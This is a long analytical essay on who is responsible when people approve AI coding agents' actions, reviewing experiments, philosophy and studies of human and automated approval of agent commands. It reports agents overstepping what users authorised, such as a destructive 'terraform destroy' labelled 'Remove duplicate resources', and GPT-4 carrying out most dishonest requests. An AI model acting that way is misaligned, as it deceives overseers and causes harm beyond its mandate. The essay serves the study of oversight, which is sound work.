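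That weakens the case for the minimum review times that Shavit and colleagues considered. A timer can stop someone from approving in half a second, but the students with the robot took as long as the others and still found fewer defects. Recording the approver's name may also help less than one would hope. The people in Caspar's study who felt more responsible and ordered fewer shocks knew that each shock would hurt. Feeling responsible can restrain people who know that an act is harmful, but it helps much less when they haven't noticed the harm.

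### A veto over a selfish decision

*Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports an experiment at the University of Jena in which people knew exactly what harm they would be allowing. It used a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and another has to accept the result. A participant acting alone could either give each person €10 or take €12 and leave the other person €2.

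In two further versions, a second decision-maker took part, either another participant or a computer. The selfish division went ahead only if both chose it, so either could block it, as an approver can block an agent's action. But the two chose at the same time, so participants weren't responding to a proposal. The computer copied the choices of people in earlier sessions, and participants knew it would choose selfishly as often as those people had.

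Before learning the outcome, participants rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Kirchkamp and Strobel report in the 2018 working paper that people who decided alone rated it 14 points higher than those who shared the decision with another person. Ratings from people who shared it with a computer differed from those of people who shared it with a person by about two points, well within the range of chance. By this measure, sharing a decision with a computer reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person.

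Sharing the decision had no clear effect on anything else. People who decided alone did not expect to feel significantly guiltier about a selfish result than people with a partner. They chose selfishly least often, followed by people with a computer partner and then people with a human partner, but these differences were not significant either. With only about 60 active decision-makers in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

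*Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), a conference version of this experiment, reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the 2018 and 2019 abstracts report none. The working paper found one clear difference between a computer and a human partner. When the computer decided, a second human still received a share of the money but had no say, and participants felt about 19 points more responsible for what that person earned. This seems reasonable, since the person could no longer look after their own interests.

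Kirchkamp and Strobel made the computer as predictable as a human partner, and they describe the difference between the two as very small. An AI agent that proposes an action and describes it confidently might have more influence or seem more to blame.

### Machines that could act instead

More experiments have measured how much control people feel than how responsible they feel. Several adapt Beyer's balloon game, in which a player can stop the balloon or leave it to a partner. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the supposedly human partner with Cozmo, a small robot that sat opposite the player and could tap a cube to stop the balloon.

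When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the result at 6.50 on an eight-point scale when they played alone and 6.23 when the robot Cozmo could have acted. Ciardo and colleagues next tried a faulty air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. The pump could save the player's points just as Cozmo could, but it made no significant difference to how much control players felt. In a later experiment with 26 people, felt control dropped about as much with Cozmo as with a human partner. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that people feel less control when acting alongside something they see as having intentions.

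That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Different people faced the robot and the pump, and the pump group gave lower ratings throughout. Players' opinions of Cozmo, including how intelligent and alive it seemed, did not predict how much control they felt. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis based on online experiments, reports that people felt less control with any partner, whether the experimenters described it as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

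The partner's ability to act may matter more than what the partner is. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people had to stop a growing circle, alone or with "Bobby", a smiling on-screen face they knew was artificial. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments, which had 123 and 102 participants. People felt less control when Bobby could also stop the circle, but not when Bobby could only watch. Dolan describes this as feeling less responsible, although participants rated how much control they felt.

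The same people judged the time between their action and its result to be shorter when Bobby could act, which usually indicates a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks one's own actions more closely when someone else could have caused the result. Whatever the explanation, two measures of the sense of agency moved in opposite directions in the same experiment, so neither is a reliable measure of how responsible people feel.

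Cozmo and Bobby could step in if the player did nothing, whereas an agent waiting for approval can't act until the person answers, so these games better model an approver who knows that an automated reviewer will also look at the command. That approver also has a partner that might prevent the loss, and the small drop in felt control that these studies report would give her another reason to rely on the reviewer.

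*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act (2026)* distinguishes people's considered judgements of their agency from their instinctive sense of it. In its experiments, people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. Caspar's commanders showed something similar with human subordinates, although they still said they felt responsible.

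People can also feel more in control than they are. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players felt more in control when the computer quietly ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command, because they did better. In a similar experiment, people still felt this way when researchers told them that the computer had improved their performance. In a flight simulator, however, people's sense of agency fell as the autopilot did more. An approver working with a very capable agent might feel in charge because the migration is going well, or might feel like a spectator. A clear description of the next action may help the approver feel in control, since people supervising an automated system felt more in control when messages told them what it was going to do next, but a misleading description might have the same effect.

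### Vague instructions and vague prompts

In the studies so far, people had little reason to want the machine to do something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave participants a financial reason in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report for them.

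| How the participant gave the report | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among the roughly half who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who tells a machine to report every roll of one as a six has specified the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out the details. Zoe Rahwan says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest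 behavior* that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

Vagueness can't explain the whole decline, because honesty fell to 75% even among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because a rule is a single decision covering all ten rolls, whereas someone who cheats without a machine has to lie each time. If so, standing rules and plan approvals could make a dubious act easier to accept for the same reason.

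People generally did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and the share did not differ reliably between the human and the model. A fourth study used a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human assistants. None of the studies tested the dial with a human assistant, so vague instructions might corrupt people just as much when another person carries them out.

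However, the human assistants were much more likely than the machines to refuse. According to the Max Planck Institute, people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, carried out 93%. When people delegated to these models instead of to a person, they were often the only ones likely to object.

A vague approval prompt can provide the same cover as the dial. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to improve her online ratings, and it proposes to "add customer reviews". If she approves without asking where the reviews come from, she gets the better ratings and can truthfully say she never asked for fake ones. Plan approval makes this easier, because one "yes" authorizes many steps that nobody has described yet. In another of Köbis's experiments, people picked an agent after seeing how it had reported past rolls. This is closer to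 approving an action than writing instructions is. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The comparison holds only if the approver has something to gain and some idea of what is going on. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave, people mostly predicted it correctly, so participants who chose the dishonest examples probably knew what they were getting. The engineer in the database example didn't want to delete the live site and didn't suspect that the command would do so. She also didn't choose the vague description, "Remove duplicate resources", and the exact command was shown beside it. The description hid a danger from her, whereas the cheats used vague instructions to avoid saying something they already knew.

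An approver in a hurry falls somewhere between the two. She doesn't want any harm, but she saves a few minutes by not finding out what the command will delete.

Köbis and colleagues measured people's behavior, so a weaker feeling of responsibility is only a likely explanation for it. They also asked participants about their moral emotions in all four studies, but could not clearly interpret the answers.

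### Approving a real agent's actions

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how responsible people feel when they approve a real action by a language-model agent and it goes wrong. Participants in the drone study approved actions that had bad outcomes, but the drone and the AI were simulated. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* concerns agents built on language models, but its participants judged the user and the AI as onlookers.

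The closest study with a working agent is *Assistant or Actor? (2026)*, in which 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for everyday tasks such as writing and sending an email. They strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (an average of 4.60 out of 5), but were less sure that they understood why the agent had acted as it did (3.75). Most rated its work highly, and some wanted to check an answer even when they believed it was right, because a mistake would have been too serious.

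The study also describes "delegation regret", which users feel when an agent does more than they think they authorised. One student had told OpenClaw to send an email as soon as it was written, and it did. The student acknowledged having asked for this, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review the message. Without denying responsibility, the student seems to have regarded the instruction and the final approval as separate decisions, and to have felt that the agent had allowed only the first.

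## When is an approver morally responsible for what the agent does?

An approver may be more or less responsible than she feels. Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. An approval prompt gives the approver some control, because she can refuse. Whether she also knows enough depends on the prompt and on her.

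### Causal power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when it helps to have a person oversee an AI system, and they give four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning she can do something that affects the risk. She needs epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of her situation, including which action would help. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

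On this account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If she also has fitting intentions, she is an effective overseer. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly is responsible for the result but ineffective as a safeguard. Nobody can be effective without being responsible, because effectiveness requires the same three conditions. If a company asks people to approve commands they can't understand, those people lack epistemic access, so they aren't an effective safeguard and the company can't fairly hold them responsible.

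The engineer's responsibility in the database example differs across three versions of the case. In the original, she saw the opaque command `terraform destroy` with the description "Remove duplicate resources". In the second, the prompt warned her, "This will delete the live database and its backups." In the third, she got this warning after 49 harmless prompts that afternoon and clicked "allow" without reading it.

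| Condition | Opaque command | Clear warning | Clear warning, fiftieth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes. Refusing would have saved the database. | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic access | Partial. She didn't know, but she could have checked. | Yes | The facts were on the screen, but she didn't take them in. |
| Self-control | Yes | Yes | Reduced, if she was too worn out to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Probably | Doubtful, if she understood the warning and still approved | Doubtful, if she had stopped trying |

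She had causal power in all three versions. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but an option that is merely unattractive still counts, and refusing would have cost her only a little time. (The one-option group in the drone study by Faas and colleagues could reject the AI's choice but not save the drone by doing so, which makes their lower sense of responsibility look fairly reasonable.)

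The opaque command is the hardest case, because it depends on what "sufficient knowledge" means. It makes more sense to include what she could reasonably have found out. If only what she actually knew counted, she wouldn't be responsible, and neither would anyone who avoids finding things out. She could have run a preview command in a few minutes. She had also found the archive herself and knew it held the old state file, so she could have worked out that the command would act on the old site. An experienced Terraform user might have seen this at once, while a beginner might not have known there was anything to check, so approving the same prompt can make one more responsible than the other.

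Given the clear warning, she is difficult to excuse. She might have had a motive for going ahead, since she wanted the migration finished and was also the person checking it. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, and give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates while guarding against unfair selection. A role conflict helps explain a bad decision and is a reason to give the two jobs to different people, but it doesn't take away her knowledge or her ability to refuse.

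### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

If responsibility requires control and knowledge, then nobody is responsible for a harm that nobody could control or foresee. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will produce more and more harms of this kind. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she has control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
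2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, by telling her what the machine will do. She answers for what it does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither of them can predict everything it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does as a result.
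5. Society is not going to give up such machines, so harms for which nobody is responsible will become more common.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

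In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's decisions and take responsibility for them, which is close to what an approval prompt does. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he rejects the idea because nobody would need the machine if every one could have an expert beside it. This objection applies to someone who uses an agent because she can't program, and who then has to approve commands she can't read, but not to a programmer who could do the work herself and uses an agent to save time.

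The approval prompt also weakens the premise about prediction. The engineer saw the command before it ran, so she did not need to predict what the agent would propose. She failed to predict the command's effect, but Terraform is ordinary software that did what its users would expect, given that state file. Her case is therefore not a gap of the kind Matthias describes. The argument for a gap is stronger when a person approves a plan before the agent has settled on the individual steps.

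### Does the gap exist?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. In Bleher and Braun's summary, moral responsibility takes several forms, and people routinely assign it in complicated situations and to unusual subjects. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Tigard develops a forward-looking kind of responsibility, aimed at correcting what went wrong. Even if nobody deserved blame for the lost database, customers could ask the engineer to explain what happened, and her employer could expect her to help restore the data and work differently in future.

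How far this answers Matthias depends on the form of responsibility in question. It shows that people can still get an explanation and a remedy. But repairing the damage doesn't show that anyone was at fault, so there could still be harms for which nobody deserves blame.

Kiener (2025) argues that the real problem is that many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap. This fits the database example better than Matthias's account. The colleague forgot the file, the developer's product described a dangerous command as routine, the employer let one person delete the live site, and the engineer didn't check. It is hard to decide how much to expect from each of them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps can arise but argues that they are sometimes welcome. That may be true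 of decisions where every option is terrible, but the engineer only had to spend a few minutes checking.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Some philosophers trace responsibility to an earlier choice when a person had little control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this approach to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. It argues that the commander still had control because he could have decided not to activate the weapon.

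This deals with control but not knowledge. The commander controlled whether the weapon ran, but he may have had no reason to expect it would choose the wrong target. Tracing works well for the drunk driver because everybody knows what alcohol does to driving. An approver's earlier choice must also have made this sort of harm foreseeable. Enabling the agent is a poor candidate because it led to the deletion only through several later mistakes. Giving the agent access that allowed it to delete the live site, with no separate backup, is a better candidate because an engineer should know what such access permits, whatever the agent later proposes.

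Baum and colleagues propose a weaker kind of responsibility, strict moral answerability, that does not require fault. They apply it to people who set an agent's rules in advance. If the agent does harm, such a person owes others an explanation of her reasons, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. An approver who had set up the agent's permissions would be answerable even if she had chosen them sensibly. Whether she also deserved blame would depend on her explanation.

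### Meaningful human control

Baum and colleagues describe two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018 for "meaningful human control" over an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it, so an earlier choice alone is not enough.

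Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished the reasons close to an action from the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car might brake and merge correctly in response to traffic and still ignore the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The agent in the database example failed in a similar way because it responded to the engineer's request to remove the duplicates but not to her much stronger wish to keep the site running.

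An approval prompt is supposed to catch such failures by letting the person's own reasons decide, which works only if her answer would change when the danger changed. The engineer would have seen "Remove duplicate resources" whether the state file listed the duplicates or the live site, and she would probably have approved it either way. Her click determined whether the command ran, but her concern for the live site did not affect her choice. With the clear warning, that concern could have changed her answer. On this view, adding a prompt gives people meaningful control only if it shows them the facts that matter to them.

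### Responsibility for no longer reading

Suppose the engineer was too tired by the fiftieth prompt to take in the warning. Whether she is responsible depends partly on how she got into that state. If she decided after ten harmless prompts to stop reading, she made that choice while alert and could have foreseen that she might miss something. She is then responsible in much the same way as the drunk driver, though the risk was smaller and less obvious.

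The approver may never have made such a decision. In Cymek's experiment, students who checked circuit boards after a robot had checked them said they had tried hard, but they missed more defects than students who worked alone. If an approver's attention fades in this way while she believes she is still checking, her failure can't be traced back to a careless choice.

Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", which can develop when a reliable system goes a long time without causing trouble. They suggest that it could be either a loss of self-control or a change in intentions. On their account the difference matters, because a person who has lost self-control isn't responsible, whereas one whose intentions have slipped is still responsible but no longer effective. In practice it may matter more whether the approver has noticed. If she realises that she is clicking without reading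 and carries on as before, she is responsible for doing so, since she could instead take a break, write a standing rule that allows the harmless commands, or tell her manager that the arrangement isn't working.

Reading less can also be a sensible response to the prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, an approver would spend about 56 hours reading for every dangerous prompt she could catch. That would be well worth the time to prevent the loss of the company's database, but not to prevent a broken test file. She can't tell which prompts are worth reading until she has read them.

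The designer can reduce approval fatigue by having the agent ask less often about harmless commands or by making dangerous ones look different. The conditions Sterz and colleagues set out allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, and the designer seems to meet those conditions. He decides which actions need approval, and he has good reason to know about approval fatigue, since Shavit and colleagues warned of it in 2023. He also has plenty of time to make his decision, while an approver may be tired after a long afternoon.

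The designer can't see each customer's files, and he may have given users settings that reduce the number of prompts. How much this excuses him depends on whether ordinary users can find those settings and whether the defaults are reasonable. An employer who expects someone to supervise an agent all afternoon on top of her other work may share responsibility.

None of this automatically reduces the engineer's responsibility. If two lifeguards are both looking at their phones when a swimmer drowns, neither can claim to be only half to blame. Her responsibility does shrink if the design made it unreasonable to expect anyone to keep reading. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do it. They argue that organisations should deliberately assign people to oversight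 and train them for it. Someone who clicks through prompts on her own laptop may have had no such preparation, and could easily become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system she barely controlled.

### Measuring the human contribution

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much a human contributed to an outcome when other parties also contributed. The paper distinguishes this causal responsibility from role responsibility, which is a person's formal duties. A person can have the final say in every decision and still make little difference to the results.

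Their measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. When there are only two possible outcomes, such as "allow" and "refuse", entropy runs from 0 bits if the outcome is always the same to 1 bit if both are equally likely. Let *Z* be the final action and *Y* the machine's output. H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the final action, and H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the machine's output is known. The human's causal responsibility is

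H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

The result is 0 when the machine's output completely determines the final action, and 1 when the action doesn't depend on that output.

Suppose that an automated system flags 20% of an agent's actions as risky and a person makes the final decision. She refuses 95% of the flagged actions and allows 95% of the others. Overall, she refuses 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23% of actions. The two entropies are then:

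- H(*Z*) = −0.23 log₂ 0.23 − 0.77 log₂ 0.77 ≈ 0.778 bits
- H(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

Dividing 0.286 by 0.778 gives about 0.37. If she followed the system 99% of the time instead, the result would be about 0.11.

But the calculation ignores why she departs from the system's advice. The result is 0.37 whether she overrides the system only when she has spotted a real mistake or whenever she rolls a one on a twenty-sided die. If she ignored the system and tossed a coin for every action, she would score 1, the highest possible. If she always did the opposite of what the system advised, she would score 0, because her decision could still be predicted perfectly from its output. So the calculation measures how unpredictable her decisions are given the system's output, which is at best a rough guide to how much judgement she contributes.

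The measure is also uninformative when the machine's output never varies. Many approval prompts include no risk rating, only the question of whether to run the command. If *Y* is the same every time, knowing it removes no uncertainty about *Z*, so H(*Z*|*Y*) equals H(*Z*). Anyone who refuses even one prompt in a thousand then scores 1, and for someone who approves everything the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Counting the command as part of the output would make *Y* vary, but then a careful approver who always refused the same dangerous commands would score 0, because the command would predict her answer.

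Approval fatigue is also a problem, because the measure assumes that people's behaviour stays stable over time. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at different times when behaviour changes. For an approver, that could mean calculating it separately for the first and last prompts of the afternoon, if there are enough of them.

### How the measure compares with what people feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated this measure for 90 students and compared it with the students' own impressions. The students played quality inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed what an automated system had concluded. The researchers varied how easily the students could tell the items apart and how accurate the system was, and calculated how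 much a perfectly rational person would have contributed in each case.

| Student's accuracy | System | Rational contribution | Measured contribution | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
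| Low (second experiment) | Good at telling items apart, but set to flag 80% of them | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The students' sense of how much they had contributed rose and fell with their measured contribution, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages. So people seem to have a fairly good idea of how much they are relying on a machine, at least when the task is simple and they learn after each decision whether they were right. An approver rarely gets such feedback. The students' impressions also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed, so an agent that seems more capable than it is might lead people to underestimate their own contribution.

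The felt ratings came from questions about reliance, such as whether the student could have done as well without the system, and not about whether the student would have to answer for a mistake. Students also answered whether a person using the system "remains responsible", and the average answers ranged from 4.0 to 5.9. The averages were lower for systems that students relied on more, but students using an accurate system still tended not to reject the idea.

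The students with low accuracy also show that a larger human contribution isn't always better. With the accurate system, they contributed far more than a rational person would have, and did worse than if they had just followed the light. Douer and Meyer compare this with the opposite extreme, an operator in a closed room who contributes almost nothing, since she authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A person's judgement improves the result only if she knows or notices something that the machine has missed, and gives it the right weight.

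### Judging a single approval

An average over many decisions can't show how responsible someone was for one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, discuss this problem using a case from 2011, when the bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. The chief executive resigned, and a later inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign over an ignored warning, given how many warnings are false.

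They propose two separate scores for single events. The first compares what the person believed with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. The engineer would score close to 0 on this, since she took her view of the command almost entirely from the prompt. The second measures how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available option. A score of 1 means she chose the best option.

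Suppose the engineer should have seen a 5% chance that the command would delete the live site, with a loss of 100 hours' work. Approving without a check had an expected loss of five hours, while the preview would have taken five minutes. Douer and Meyer's formula raises *e* to the power of the difference in value, so the result depends on the unit. Her approval scores less than 0.01 if the difference is measured in hours, but 0.54 if it is measured in eight-hour working days. Running the preview was the better choice in either unit, even though nearly everything she believed about the command had come from the agent.

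## How often do approvers stop a harmful action?

The engineer in the database example approved a destructive command. How unusual that is depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses. The largest study of human catch rates so far appears to be one Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

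Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

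The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

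If a company had both the person and the automated reviewer check every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That total is the 937 the reviewer caught plus 6 that only the person caught. The combined catch rate is about 0.6 percentage points higher than the reviewer's alone and 76 points higher than the person's alone.

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). This offers little support for the argument that a person should stay involved because people notice different things from machines. The commands the reviewer missed may have been less obviously harmful. A person who saw only the commands it had passed might do even worse, as did the students in Cymek's experiment who checked circuit boards after a robot.

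Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

People usually call this decline approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, most of them harmless. But about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on, so fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers missed them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If fast clickers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers, part of the decline reflects who was still answering prompts by then.

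### Would people do better in their own code?

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved as people do at work. They were working in unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 82% of those who answered said they were more willing to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers may therefore have sensibly taken less care than they would at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

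Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and its reviewer specifically targets irreversible and destructive actions, which are the sort of thing a study of "clearly dangerous" commands would include. On other material the reviewer may do worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, where the user's aim was clear but the target or the possible damage was not. Automated systems missed some of the overreach in that test, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

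A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. It did report in an earlier article that the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff. Indiscriminate blocking therefore doesn't explain the automated reviewer's high catch rate.

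Simon Willison, a developer who writes independently about AI tools, found the main result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that an automated reviewer is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

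These doubts probably don't reverse the result, because the gap is so wide. If people working in their own code were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch about 41%, still less than half the automated reviewer's rate. However, the study measured how people respond to a long series of prompts, and they may do far better when examining a single command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier article, Anthropic called the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Both statements are compatible with a 13.6% catch rate if careful approvers are rare, or if most people can be careful only occasionally.

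### What Claude Code users do

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier article. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) gives a rate of about 96% for the automated reviewer in the code editor Cursor. Human approvers have a similar rate, and judging how well they review requires knowing which few actions they refuse.

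The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything it proposes. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since a user may just prefer a different approach. But the rejection rate does suggest that people engage more when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on, which few people have about routine actions such as listing the contents of a folder.

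Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some kind of shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). Anthropic reports that 5% allow every such command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. About 62% had at some point either told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in that mode.

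Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let the agent run without any approvals more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%.

A catch rate overstates how much harm the prompts prevent, because it leaves out harmful actions that never triggered a prompt. If a quarter of harmful actions happened with prompts switched off, approvers who caught 13.6% of the rest would stop only about 10% of the total.

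Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

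This evidence comes from real work, unlike the evidence from the study of testers, but nobody assigned these users to a mode. People who follow Anthropic's advice review changes to live systems by hand, and mistakes do the most damage in those sessions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems tend to flag sessions in which the automated reviewer has just blocked something, those sessions would add harmless cases to the total and make the reviewer look better. The comparison is consistent with the study's result but doesn't add much independent support.

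### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many described shortcuts, with 32% saying they check which file the request names and 25% saying they look mainly at the command or title.

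Approvers also sort requests by type. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let the agent read something than take other actions. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 62% would never give it access to sensitive data, but only 23% ruled out deletion. Several interviewees just considered whether the request made sense for the task they had set.

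This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it would have partly worked for the engineer. `terraform destroy` deletes resources, so it should have made her look more closely. But she had just asked the agent to remove duplicates, so she expected the command. People who rely on surprise as a warning will tend to miss harmful actions that look like the next step in the task they requested.

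Time pressure overrides the sorting. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, deciding not to read anything, and testing the result afterwards. Another complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third, who reads each request before approving or refusing it, called this exhausting.

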